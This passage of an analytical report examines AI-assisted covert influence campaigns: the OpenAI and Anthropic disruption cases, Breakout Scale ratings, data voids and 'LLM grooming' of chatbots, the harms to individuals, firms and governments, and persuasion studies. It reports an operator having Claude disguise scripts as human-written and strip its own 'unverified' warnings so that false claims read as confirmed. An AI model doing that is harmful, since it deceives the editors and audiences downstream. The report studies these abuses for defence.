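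Reports to a superior are not reliable evidence, because the writers want to look successful. OpenAI found that the operators had claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with, which also makes it harder to say which organisation they belonged to. They claimed to be behind an invented story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs, and behind graffiti against him in Buenos Aires. Lautman notes that earlier reporting had linked both to Politology, a Russian network that grew out of the operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner Group. If these claims were true, the operators probably worked for Politology, but they might equally have been taking credit for another group's work. They had repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and Wagner, but OpenAI did not attribute the operation to either.

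### A school event in Lima

The operators' most successful deception used emails rather than a fake news site. By their own account, they wrote to schools in Lima in May 2026 from an address that appeared to belong to the regional education authority, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Nationalists admire Bandera for leading a drive for Ukrainian independence before and during the Second World War, but many others, particularly in Poland, revile him because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. The operators reported that some schools had complied and sent back photographs.

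Outside evidence supports part of this account. The Peruvian outlet Extra reported that one such event took place at a school. A Polish news report about it then prompted a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest banning anyone who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. OpenAI wrote that the fake had "both fed on, and fed into" tensions between Ukrainians and Poles.

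A fact-checker would have confirmed the story, since a school really had held the event. The only forgery was an email to the schools, and teachers had no reason to publish what looked like a routine instruction. By the time the story reached Poland, the politician was responding to a news report about a real event. The story misled readers by implying that the event happened because Ukraine or its supporters were spreading extremist ideas in Peruvian classrooms.

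Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI rated Dark Clark Category Five, the first operation it had disrupted at that level. NPR attributes the rating to the politician's public response. The rating therefore depends heavily on one person's reaction to one episode, and most of the operators' other activity had much less reach.

### Outlets that pass the story on

Once a genuine outlet has carried a claim, readers and reporters can cite the outlet without asking where it got the story. Even operators who have their own outlet may therefore want to place material in someone else's. The Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic already had Radio Lengo Songo, a station created by Wagner, but still arranged for its material to appear on the national broadcaster. In exchange for the airtime, the broadcaster received places on a Russian state training programme for foreign journalists. Local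 listeners then heard Russian state material as part of ordinary national programming.

Much of the concealment was in the wording. The operator gave Claude pro-Russian and anti-French talking points and had it remove formatting typical of AI text so that the scripts would pass for the work of a Central African journalist. He also forged government documents, including some that appeared to come from the defence ministry. Claude refused when he asked it to name real people as militants to provoke the security forces into acting against them. He then attributed the material to anonymous sources instead. Journalists use anonymous sources to protect people who risk talking to them, but an operator can use the same convention when no source exists.

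Anthropic rated the operation Category Four because the content aired daily on the station and also appeared in local news outlets and on Telegram channels. In another case, linked to Russian state media, Claude marked claims it had produced for an operator as unverified, and the operator then told it to delete the warnings and present everything as confirmed. An editor who received the text later would have had no way to know about the warnings.

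Evidence about people and money helped expose the Central African operation as much as its text did. INPACT's All Eyes on Wagner project, which tracks the Wagner Group, gave Anthropic the tip that started its investigation and independently confirmed who was involved. Anthropic linked the operator to Politology, the network that may also be behind Dark Clark.

Outlets keep records such as the emails in which an author pitched an article and the date a claim first appeared. But the public evidence can disappear once a deception is exposed. The Middle East Monitor has taken down the invented authors' pages, though the posts on Daily Kos were still up when NPR reported on them.

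### When a chatbot repeats the claim

A chatbot can remove the last visible connection between a claim and its source. If the claim was in the model's training data, the model may reproduce it without any record of the page it came from. A chatbot that searches the web may instead combine several pages into one answer. It can list those pages, but a reader who does not open the links sees only a fluent paragraph from a product they use every day.

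A campaign can exploit the second route most easily when nobody else has written about the subject. If a voter asks a chatbot about infected milk on the day the story comes out, the fake news site may be the only page that matches. Researchers call this lack of other sources a data void.

Researchers disagree about how far Russia has succeeded in deliberately planting claims in chatbots. The argument centres on the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. NewsGuard concluded that the network was flooding the web with articles to influence AI models, a practice known as "LLM grooming".

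In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (*HKS Misinformation Review*, 2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reported a much lower figure. Of the four chatbots' answers they tested, 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda websites. These references came mostly in answers to questions on which reliable outlets had published little, so the researchers blamed gaps in the available information more than successful manipulation. The choice of questions may explain part of the difference between the two results. NewsGuard asked about each claim in three ways, one of which imitated a person trying to spread it, so its figure is a poor guide to what an ordinary user would see.

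Two tests from 2026 provide evidence that data voids matter. In August, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions built on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a famous monastery in Kyiv, though it was Russia that had shelled it. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

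The Global Disinformation Index, which monitors disinformation, chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage to test two models. Its report *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) examined 128 answers from each model. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-directed or Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of its answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71%. Because of how the subjects were chosen, these percentages would be much too high as estimates for questions in general. Still, a model that rejects a famous falsehood may repeat an obscure one because it finds nothing to contradict it.

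The two explanations also overlap because, as GDI points out, a hostile state can create a data void as well as exploit one. A campaign that invents a new subject does not need the millions of articles used to groom a model, because at first there is no honest reporting to outnumber.

Whether a claim loses its source depends on how the chatbot's answer presents it. GDI does not object to a chatbot citing a hostile site if the chatbot identifies the site clearly and adds context or a rebuttal. A citation at least gives an investigator a source to check. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) concerned answers in which the outlet was still visible. When an answer gives no source, an investigator has to compare its wording and details with material already known to come from the campaign, and may find that several innocent websites have since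 repeated the claim.

GDI suggested that developers could keep an updated list of sites tied to hostile states and exclude them from searches. That might stop a chatbot from using the Pravda websites, but it would not catch an article published in a genuine magazine under an invented author's name, or a true report of a school event that Russian operators had arranged.

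## How one campaign harms individuals, firms and governments

A false story does damage only when somebody acts on it. The dairy loses money only if shoppers change brands, and the angry letters can affect a decision only if an official takes them seriously. Any of these steps can fail. A campaign may publish thousands of posts that nobody reads, or reach people who keep buying the same milk.

Investigators have observed some losses directly. Researchers have measured other effects in experiments, usually by asking people what they believe or what they would do. Many of the losses that companies and officials warn about have not happened yet.

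### Individuals

The people linked to the MEK, the exiled Iranian opposition group, invented spokespeople and also impersonated a real activist. They had their shared AI agent clone his personal Telegram account and told it, in Persian, that it was now him. Claude read about 8,400 of his posts to copy his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise the account was AI-assisted. The impersonators also sent an invented breaking-news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

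The activist's contacts already trusted him, and the operators used that trust without his consent, whereas a stranger with the same headline would have had to earn it first. They also analysed almost 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran. Other files grouped people by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history.

Anthropic observed the impersonation and profiling but did not report what happened to the activist or his contacts afterwards, so the harms to them are feared rather than confirmed. If the Iranian authorities obtained the files, the people in them could be in serious danger. The activist might also be held responsible for messages he never wrote, and his contacts would have good reason to doubt him because those messages sounded like him.

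Defamation harms people by changing what others think of them. Before Moldova's parliamentary election of September 2025, the former editor of Sputnik Moldova spread invented, defamatory claims about the country's president, Maia Sandu. Several Russian and Moldovan outlets repeated the same story, so each seemed to confirm the others. Anthropic could match only some of the editor's output to published material, including a Telegram post with about 2,000 views. Sandu's party won the election, though the claims may have lost it some votes.

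Most targets, unlike a president, have no press office to answer through. The operation linked to the United Arab Emirates compiled dossiers on UN special rapporteurs, independent experts who had criticised the country's conduct in Sudan. It also compiled dossiers on journalists and 18 members of the European Parliament. Anthropic could not confirm that the dossiers, or the testimony the operation ghost-wrote for the UN Human Rights Council, reached the intended audiences.

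A person who loses a job over an invented scandal has lost enough to make suing worthwhile, but the only party they can identify may be an outlet that repeated the claim in good faith.

Harassment depends more on volume. One insulting comment does little harm, but hundreds a day can drive a person off a platform or frighten others away from them. Attackers can also use mass reporting, in which many accounts complain about the same person to try to get that person suspended. In a surveillance case, Anthropic found that an operator aligned with the Chinese government was planning a campaign of bots and mass reporting against journalists from the Uyghur diaspora. A suspended journalist loses an audience, and readers may assume that the journalist broke the rules.

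### Firms

On 22 May 2023, a picture of black smoke beside an official-looking building spread on Twitter with the claim that it showed an explosion near the Pentagon, the headquarters of the US defence department. Jamaica Observer's *Fake image of Pentagon explosion briefly sends jitters through stock market* describes how the picture began to spread widely shortly after the New York stock market opened. RT repeated the claim to more than three million followers. An account that falsely implied a link to Bloomberg News, and had a tick that made it look verified, also shared it. Experts saw telltale signs of AI in the picture.

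The S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, briefly fell by 0.3%, while government bonds and gold, which investors tend to buy when they are frightened, began to rise. Fear is a more likely explanation than chance, because bonds and gold moved as one would expect after an attack. But share prices often move by 0.3% for no obvious reason, and Snopes wrote only that the picture "may have caused" the dip.

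The index was positive again by 10:11, according to The Express Tribune, which reports a smaller fall of 0.15%. The county fire department did not tweet its denial until just before 10:30, according to PolitiFact fact-checker Kertscher. If both times are right, traders had worked out that the story was false, or at least stopped worrying about it, before the tweet.

An investor who sold $10,000 worth of shares at the bottom of a 0.3% fall and bought them back after the recovery lost about $30, and whoever took the other side gained the same amount. The false picture moved money between strangers in sums too small for anyone to pursue, and did no known lasting damage to a company. Fortune (2023) pointed out that somebody could have planned the fall and profited from it, but that was speculation. The New Arab reported that the earliest post that journalists found came from an account promoting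 the QAnon conspiracy theory, and that nobody knew where the picture had originated.

A person who wants to profit from a false story about one company has to trade in its shares, which leaves a record. Tech Times UK's *Man Used ChatGPT to Fake £154 Million Oil Company Takeover* (2026) reports that Christopher Woolcott admitted creating fake financial documents and identities, with guidance from ChatGPT, to promote a nonexistent takeover bid for Touchstone Exploration, an oil company on London's market for smaller firms. He owned shares in the company worth nearly £70,000 and hoped to double their value. Anyone who bought at the inflated price would have paid for his profit, but his admission does not establish how much other investors lost.

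Better measurements of what false news costs companies predate generative AI. In September 2008, a six-year-old article about the bankruptcy of United Airlines' parent company resurfaced online and investors mistook it for news, though nobody had set out to deceive them. The company's shares lost as much as 76% of their value within minutes, before the exchange halted trading. They rebounded once the mistake became clear, but three trading sessions later they were still below the range that economists would have expected from wider market movements.

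Deliberate fakes can also hurt companies that nobody has lied about. Researchers who studied fake articles on investment websites found that trading and price swings increased for the companies they covered, mainly small ones with many private investors. After a US regulator's investigation made the fakes public, investors reacted less to everything on those sites, including genuine news. A small firm with good results would then have found it harder to get investors' attention.

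The best-known figures for AI-driven campaigns are projections. In February 2025, two British firms, Say No to Disinfo and Fenimore Harper Communications, published a study of whether AI-made rumours could start a bank run, in which many depositors withdraw their money at once. The firms used AI to make false headlines, fake websites and social media posts suggesting that customers' money was not safe, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Study suggests AI-generated ‘fake news’ could harm banks* (2025). Roughly 80% of respondents said they were likely to share such material after seeing it.

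The firms polled 500 UK residents, according to Tech Monitor. After exposure to the rumours, 33.6% said they were extremely likely to move their money and 27.2% somewhat likely, a total of 60.8%. The study projected that 1,000 adverts would make at least 405 people withdraw. Multiplying that by an average balance of £8,267 gives

405 × £8,267 ≈ £3.3 million

and the projection rose to £10.7 million with an allowance for people passing the rumour on. Cyprus Mail (2025) reported the more striking version, that £10 spent on adverts could move as much as £1 million.

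The projection depends heavily on people doing what they told the pollsters. If everyone who said they were at least somewhat likely to move their money did so, 1,000 viewers would produce 608 withdrawals. The projected 405 is two thirds of that, which makes little allowance for people who change their minds and even less for those who never notice the advert. Survey respondents are shown the rumour and can answer without the trouble of moving an account. On an ordinary day, many people would scroll past the advert, and others would look for a statement from the bank. If one viewer in a hundred moved the average balance, 1,000 adverts would shift about £83,000.

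Customers who move their money out of a bank do not necessarily lose any of it. At the time, the UK guaranteed deposits up to £85,000, so a typical customer who moved £8,267 out of fear had been in little danger and lost mainly time. The bank is in trouble only if withdrawals come faster than it can raise cash. Depositors at Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion within 24 hours in 2023, but that bank had large losses on its bonds, so its customers had a real reason to leave.

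The danger is therefore greatest for a bank that is already weak, where a false rumour might cause a run that would otherwise have come later or not at all. Revolut's head of financial crime told Reuters that such a run was unlikely but possible. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries that keeps a database of AI incidents, classified the study as a hazard rather than an incident because no run had taken place (*AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns*, 2025).

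### Governments

One way false stories harm governments is by taking up staff time. The fire department in Arlington, the county where the Pentagon is located, had to tell the public that there was no explosion and no danger. Officials in Latin America had to answer some of Dark Clark's forgeries. A single denial takes little time, but the operator can produce new claims faster than anyone can check them. If officials spent two hours on each of the 300 false stories from the Bangladeshi operation, they would need 600 hours, or fifteen working weeks, so they would probably leave most of the stories unanswered.

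Public consultations are easier to distort, because officials use the number and tone of the replies to judge what people want. Suppose the agriculture ministry receives 100 genuine letters about milk inspections, of which 40 are angry. If a campaign sends 400 fake angry letters, the angry share rises from 40% to 88% (440 of 500). The student who sent machine-written comments to Idaho in 2019 as a demonstration showed that such letters can get through, but evidence that a covert campaign has changed an official decision this way is much harder to find.

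If a ministry discovers the fakes and throws out every letter that resembles machine writing, it will probably reject some from real farmers, including those who used a chatbot to improve their English. If it stops giving weight to letters at all, everyone who wrote honestly loses a way to be heard.

Disrupted emergency response is mostly a feared harm rather than an observed one. Arlington's emergency services knew there had been no explosion at the Pentagon, so they could quickly deny the report. During a real fire or flood, the same staff would have to check a false report while dealing with true ones. They might send a crew to the wrong street, or residents might ignore an evacuation order because they had seen a convincing fake notice cancelling it.

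The largest observed harm to a government is probably the loss of an election, as when Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the 2024 presidential vote. Such cases are rare, and governments have no standard way to add up smaller harms. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, found no agreed framework for measuring the effects of foreign influence operations on the UK. This makes it hard for officials to decide which operations deserve a response.

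Surveys of concern about misinformation are much easier to find than measurements of the harm it causes. The Greater London Authority's review *Misinformation and disinformation in London* (2026) cites a survey in which 90% of UK respondents were concerned about the effect of misinformation on society, but only 63% about its effect on themselves. Some may have been thinking of societal harm in Smuha's sense, and others may have believed that other people were easier to fool. In *Experts disagree on how to fight AI disinformation*, 54 experts rated the political threat from video deepfakes at 6.31 out of 7 on average. For health, they were most worried about AI-written text, at 5.80. These ratings could be useful for deciding what to study, but they do not show how much damage anyone has suffered.

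### Data centres, tariffs and ChatGPT

One pair of campaigns threatened individuals, firms and governments. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. Their operators wrote to ChatGPT in Chinese and asked for comments and pictures, mostly in English, to post on social media.

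In a campaign that OpenAI called "Data Center Bandwagon", operators posed as Americans and blamed the data centres that run AI for rising electricity bills. They asked an AI model for comic strips about a power grid's capacity auction, in which the grid pays power stations to be available when demand is high. Accounts that were likely fake posted the comics on X, next to links to genuine news reports. The operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients.

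The operators deceived readers about who was speaking, but much of their material was not obviously false. Data centres do use a great deal of electricity, and the operators took details from a real regional newspaper.

The other campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", produced cartoons and comments accusing the United States of using tariffs to dominate technology. Its operators specified that the cartoons could show President Trump but not China's leader, Xi Jinping. They also requested material in Italian, Japanese and the form of written Chinese used in Taiwan. Their requests resembled the work of people in China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution employed them.

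From late 2025, a related set of X accounts attacked OpenAI by claiming that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data and that their lives had suffered as a result. OpenAI said this was entirely false. None of the accounts appeared to have used ChatGPT to write these claims, so OpenAI had to connect them to the campaign through their behaviour. They reposted the campaign's material, and some quoted the same unrelated post as the campaign's accounts within a few hours of each other.

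| Who could have been harmed | How the harm would have come about | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|---|
| Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li", and other critics abroad | Insults in bulk could wear them down or discourage their followers | ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on Li; the operators tried to harass several others |
| ChatGPT's users | People might have closed accounts they needed, or worried about a theft that never happened | No evidence that the claim spread beyond X |
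| OpenAI | Customers might have left, and business clients might have demanded costly reassurance | Little or no visible engagement with most posts |
| Companies building data centres | Stronger local opposition could delay permits | No meaningful spread beyond the operation's own activity |
| American local and national governments | Officials might overestimate public opposition to data centres or tariffs | No sign that the campaign had shifted public opinion |

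OpenAI placed "Tech and Tariffs" in Category One of the Breakout Scale, so the harms to the two sets of companies, ChatGPT's users and governments remained possibilities. The attempted harassment is different, because an insult can hurt its target even when nobody else reads it.

OpenAI argued that the attack on its reputation still mattered because it resembled earlier ones. In 2022, the pro-Chinese Spamouflage network used fake accounts to criticise Lynas, an Australian producer of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. Lynas was planning a processing plant in Texas. The network later targeted Appia in Canada and USA Rare Earth after announcements about new production in North America. Researchers concluded that the network aimed to damage competitors of China's industry. The similarity supports OpenAI's view of the motive, but it does not show that the rare-earth companies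 lost money.

OpenAI investigated the campaign but was also one of its targets, and it needs data centres for its own business. A sceptic could suspect it of publishing the case to make opponents of data centres look like dupes of China. However, OpenAI reported that the campaign had failed and acknowledged that the operators were exploiting existing public concerns. The table leaves out another group of possible victims, Americans whose electricity bills really are higher and whose complaints may now be easier to dismiss as Chinese propaganda.

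### The liar's dividend

A politician can benefit from dismissing genuine evidence of wrongdoing as fake, even when no campaign has produced any fakes. This benefit is called the liar's dividend.

The political scientists Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether politicians benefit from dismissing true stories as fake, in five experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Each participant read or watched a real story about an insensitive or embarrassing remark by one of four politicians no longer in office, two from each main party. In four of the experiments, the politician then either stayed silent or called the story fake. In calling it fake, the politician either stressed how hard it had become to know what was true or blamed political opponents. The researchers had written these dismissals, and told participants so at the end.

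Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician. Among people who had read the story, the dismissal that stressed uncertainty raised support by 0.17 standard deviations on average, and the one that blamed opponents raised it by 0.21. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) In the first experiment, 44% of those who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a dismissal. Even people who favoured the other party became somewhat more supportive.

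Two experiments each tested both dismissals on people who had watched a video, and support rose in only one of the four tests. Blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022, just after the US midterm elections, but had no detectable effect in February 2021. Partisan feeling after the elections may explain the change. Greater familiarity with deepfakes may also explain it, since the share of participants who had never heard of them fell from 22% to 8% between the two experiments.

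These results may understate the problem today, because people have much less reason now than in 2022 to think that a convincing video is hard to fake. But the experiments could also exaggerate how much a dismissal helps a politician, because participants saw it straight after the scandal. In real life it would compete with further reporting, and in one of the experiments a fact-check largely removed the small gain in support.

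The dividend may also owe less to AI than its name suggests. Another experiment compared an apology, a plain denial and a claim that the story was misinformation. Claiming misinformation won 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologising but only 0.06 more than a plain denial, and the second difference could easily be due to chance. Politicians may therefore be getting much the same benefit that liars got long before deepfakes. Alternatively, as Schiff, Schiff and Bueno suggest, plain denials may also have become more effective now that people expect fakes. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

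It is also unclear whether the dismissals worked by making people disbelieve the story. Earlier experiments found no reliable change in belief, but when the researchers asked more directly whether the politician had "really said" the words, 44% of those who saw no response believed it, compared with 35% or 36% of those who saw a dismissal. Some participants may have rewarded the politician for fighting back, whether or not they believed the excuse.

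The researchers had also expected false claims of misinformation to reduce trust in the media, but found no such effect compared with silence. A single statement may not be enough to change an attitude that people form over years. According to the GLA's review, the share of people in the UK who trust most news most of the time fell from 51% in 2015 to 35% in 2025. Seven of those years came before ChatGPT, so AI can't be the whole explanation.

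Real cases are harder to interpret than survey experiments. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined public reactions in Sudan after a politician named Ardol claimed on Twitter that a damaging recording was AI-generated. He argued that samples of the speakers' voices were publicly available and that the technology was advanced enough to copy them. Most people who discussed the question rejected this because they thought the inside jokes and local jargon were beyond what AI could produce at the time. Yet reactions to his tweet showed less trust and more uncertainty than reactions to a tweet carrying an actual deepfake. People may have distrusted the politician's excuse, which would mean it failed, or they may no longer have known whether the recording was real.

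## How far the content reaches and how much it persuades

The damage a campaign does depends on how many people see its content, believe it and act on it. Suppose the milk campaign posts 10,000 messages and 200,000 people see at least one. If 2% of them come to believe the story and 5% of those believers change brands, the dairy loses

200,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 200 customers

Publishing ten times as many posts would gain a campaign little if the same people saw them. The number of posts is the easiest thing to measure, and the evidence gets thinner from views to beliefs to behaviour. AI companies can count what a campaign's operators generate. Social media companies can count views, and outsiders can see some of those counts. Researchers study belief mostly through survey experiments. They have hardly any measurements of changed behaviour, such as a changed vote, that they can tie to an AI-made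 campaign.

### Sixteen ratings from 2026

Between February and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported ratings for sixteen operations or groups of operations on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation has spread beyond its own accounts.

| Category | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| One | Tech and Tariffs | The Kenyan operator |
| Two | Data Center Bandwagon | LKM's fake news sites; the Malaysian platform; the MEK-linked network |
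| Three | The International Burke Institute (lower end); Fish Food, linked to the Russian network Rybar (top end) | Three Iranian state-aligned operations, rated together; the Bangladeshi operation; the UAE-linked operation |
| Four | Trolling Stone, which defended an alleged cult leader in Argentina, and No Bell, which placed pro-Russian articles in Africa (both low end); Bogus Bylines | The radio operation in the Central African Republic |
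| Five | Dark Clark | None |

OpenAI's June report gave a category only for Tech and Tariffs, which it placed in Category One. CyberScoop reported that the two June campaigns received a One and a Two, so Data Center Bandwagon must be in Category Two. OpenAI did not rate a Chinese police-linked programme of online harassment and propaganda, and Anthropic did not rate the Russian state media employees who used Claude.

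Five of the sixteen operations reached Category Four or Five, and all five got material into established outlets. Their own social media accounts did much worse. Trolling Stone ran Facebook pages that posed as Argentinian news outlets. The pages typically had a few hundred followers each, and a typical post drew fewer than ten reactions. The operation earned its rating because regional news sites published some of its articles. No Bell placed articles on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) found 53 articles with his byline and no credible evidence that he existed. No Bell's largest Facebook page had about 3,000 followers.

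Established media seem to carry a campaign furthest partly because of how the scale is defined. An operation enters Category Four when mainstream media repeat its content, however few people read the article. Fish Food supplied material to Rybar, whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, and one of Fish Food's tweets had more than 150,000 views. OpenAI still rated it below No Bell because no mainstream outlet had picked up its content. Many more people may have seen Fish Food's posts than Dr Godsin's articles.

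Some evidence for the advantage of established outlets does not depend on the categories. Anthropic found that the material had the widest genuine reach where state media distributed it by radio and global television, because those broadcasters already had audiences. Even there, the only post with a published view count, on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel, had about 2,000 views. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bogus Bylines placed almost 100 articles in real outlets, but that the articles often drew few comments or reactions.

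Dark Clark drew responses from a government and from fact-checkers. Johnson describes a fake recording from the protests in Bolivia in May 2026, in which a supposed employee of the state water company said that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government issued a denial. In Ecuador, fact-checkers examined a TikTok video that accused the government of using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. These responses show that the claims reached people whose job is to watch for them, but not how many residents of La Paz heard the recording or whether any of them acted on it.

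### Seven tweets from one prompt

Tweets from a Fish Food operator allow a rare comparison of how far similar writing spreads from different accounts. The operator asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them posted by six different accounts on X. The most-seen tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least-seen had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. The views differed by a factor of more than 2,600 and the follower counts by a factor of about 725.

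Most of the difference in views therefore matches the difference in followers, and OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI. Six tweets are a small sample, and some wordings may have been catchier than others. But the result fits what Ben Nimmo, by then an investigator at OpenAI, told reporters about the company's first five cases. AI helped operators produce and translate more content, he said, but without a credible way to put it in front of people, "you're going to struggle getting it across" (Michigan Public, 2024).

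Views are also a weak measure of attention. Another Russian operation, which OpenAI called Stop News, used an AI newsreader in videos for African audiences. Its YouTube channel showed about 255,000 views across 50 videos, or about 5,100 each, but OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had reshared them or the media had cited them. The operation's main X account had 172 followers. Operators can also buy or manufacture views, as the Malaysian platform's control panel was designed to do, so a high count may not mean that more people watched.

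The lowest engagement figures come from an operator's own records. The Chinese police-linked user had ChatGPT polish status reports, one of which stated that the unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or 0.3%, had received over 300 shares or comments. Operators usually exaggerate their success to their superiors, so such a poor result is more believable than a boast would be. In the same unit's campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, the videos OpenAI found on one YouTube channel had at most four views each.

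The same reports claimed that dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up entirely after harassment. OpenAI could not confirm all of these claims but thought they deserved to be taken seriously. If they are true, the unit had its greatest effect on people it attacked directly, and view counts would not measure that effect.

### What the companies catch

These sixteen operations are not a fair sample of all campaigns, and the errors run in both directions.

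An AI company can stop a campaign while its operators are still preparing it. Anthropic says it closed LKM's account before the network of fake news sites could build a genuine audience. In such a case, a Category Two rating reflects only how far the campaign had got when the company intervened. If companies catch most campaigns early, the ratings will understate how far such campaigns would have gone if left alone.

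The choice of cases has the opposite effect. Companies report on the operations they find most notable, so dull, unnoticed campaigns are less likely to appear. Investigators also find it easier to trace a campaign when journalists or fact-checkers have already written about it.

A third group hardly appears in the reports because its operators run open-weight models on their own computers. In October 2025, the Chinese user asked ChatGPT to help plan the campaign against Takaichi, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead with other tools. OpenAI learned of this only because the user wanted help with the report. Nobody knows how many operators never reveal themselves this way, or whether their campaigns do better.

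For the same reason, the ratings can't show whether AI campaigns are becoming more effective. Dark Reading reported that none of the first five operations OpenAI rated, in May 2024, scored above Two. Six of the eight that OpenAI rated in 2026 scored Three or higher. Operators may have improved, but OpenAI may also have become better at following content after it leaves ChatGPT, or more selective about which cases to publish. Ratings can also rest on evidence that later looks weaker. OpenAI first put Stop News in Category Three largely because of apparent partnerships with other organisations, then returned to the question in 2025.

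### How persuasive the text is

Experiments avoid the problem of reach by showing people the message. The best-known early test is *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), by Goldstein, Chao and colleagues. They took six articles from covert campaigns that investigators had traced to Russia or Iran, and had GPT-3 write new ones making the same points. They asked 8,221 American adults whether they agreed with each article's main claim.

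Among people who had not read an article on the subject, 24.4% agreed with the propaganda's claim. Reading the original propaganda raised agreement to 47.4%, and reading GPT-3's version raised it to 43.5%. When a person improved the instructions or discarded GPT-3's weaker articles, its text could be as persuasive as the original.

GPT-3 is now many generations old, so the experiment mainly sets a lower limit on how well a model can write propaganda. The test conditions also favoured the propaganda, because participants read a whole article, often on a subject they knew little about, and answered straight afterwards without hearing the other side. The later survey experiment with DCWeekly's articles similarly found that those written with AI were about as convincing as the copied ones.

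A chatbot can also answer a reader's objections. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested this in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). In three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after.

Two OpenAI models moved people's views 41% and 52% further in a chat than with a 200-word message. A month later, 36% to 42% of the chats' effect remained. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved people's views by an average of 15.9 points.

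Much of the persuasive effect came from how the researchers prepared the models. Extra training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51%, and the choice of instructions by up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point. The most effective instruction was to give people plenty of facts and evidence. But the models that made more factual claims also got more of them wrong. With that instruction, the share of GPT-4o's claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

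This trade-off does not show that false claims persuade better than true ones. A model that makes 25 claims in nine minutes may run out of good evidence and invent some, while the persuasion comes from the number of claims. An honest campaigner has a reason to avoid invented claims, since exposure would be embarrassing, but an operator with no reputation to lose can accept them.

### Nine minutes of attention

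The participants in these experiments were paid and chatted for about nine minutes on average. Someone scrolling through a social media feed may give a post a second or two, may not read it, may distrust the account, and will see dozens of other messages that day. Survey participants also know they will be asked a question, and may adjust their answers to what the researchers seem to want.

Suppose a chatbot moves people 10 points if they finish a long conversation, but only one in 200 of those it contacts stays that long. If the rest are unaffected, the average shift is

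10 ÷ 200 = 0.05 points

which nobody would notice. An operator might still be satisfied. Contacting a million people would produce 5,000 long conversations, and software makes each failed attempt cheap. The obstacle then becomes the platform, which would probably notice an account that sent a million unsolicited messages.

An operator can also start with people who already want to talk, such as the contacts of the activist whose account the MEK-linked group cloned. This is much closer to the experimental conditions than a post from a stranger. But it limits the operator to one person's contacts, and nobody has shown that any of those contacts changed their opinions.

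### The sceptics

Sceptics think these obstacles will keep the effects of AI small. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were "overblown" and answered three worries.

One concern is that AI will produce more misinformation. Skeptics reply that demand limits how much of it people consume, since those who want it can already find plenty for free and a great many false posts already go unnoticed. The people who read the most misinformation tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions. Conspiracy theories are easy to find online all over the world but are more popular in more corrupt countries, a difference that would be harder to explain if supply were the main limit. People's attention is also finite, so extra posts mostly compete with one another.

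The second worry is that AI will improve the quality of misinformation. Simon, Altay and Mercier pointed out that forgers have had Photoshop for decades, and that most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and would never see the improved fakes. AI can also improve reliable journalism. If people see 20 reliable articles for every misleading one, a small improvement in all 20 would outweigh an equal improvement in the one. Using estimates of how rare misinformation is, they calculated that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news for misinformation to gain more overall.

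That calculation wrongly treats articles as interchangeable. Twenty slightly better reports about local sport do not make up for one convincing false report that the water is about to be cut off.

The third worry is personalisation. The sceptics argued that AI makes tailored messages easier to write but not to deliver, and that tailoring political adverts has small and unreliable effects. In later experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, personalisation added less than one point, which supports the second claim.

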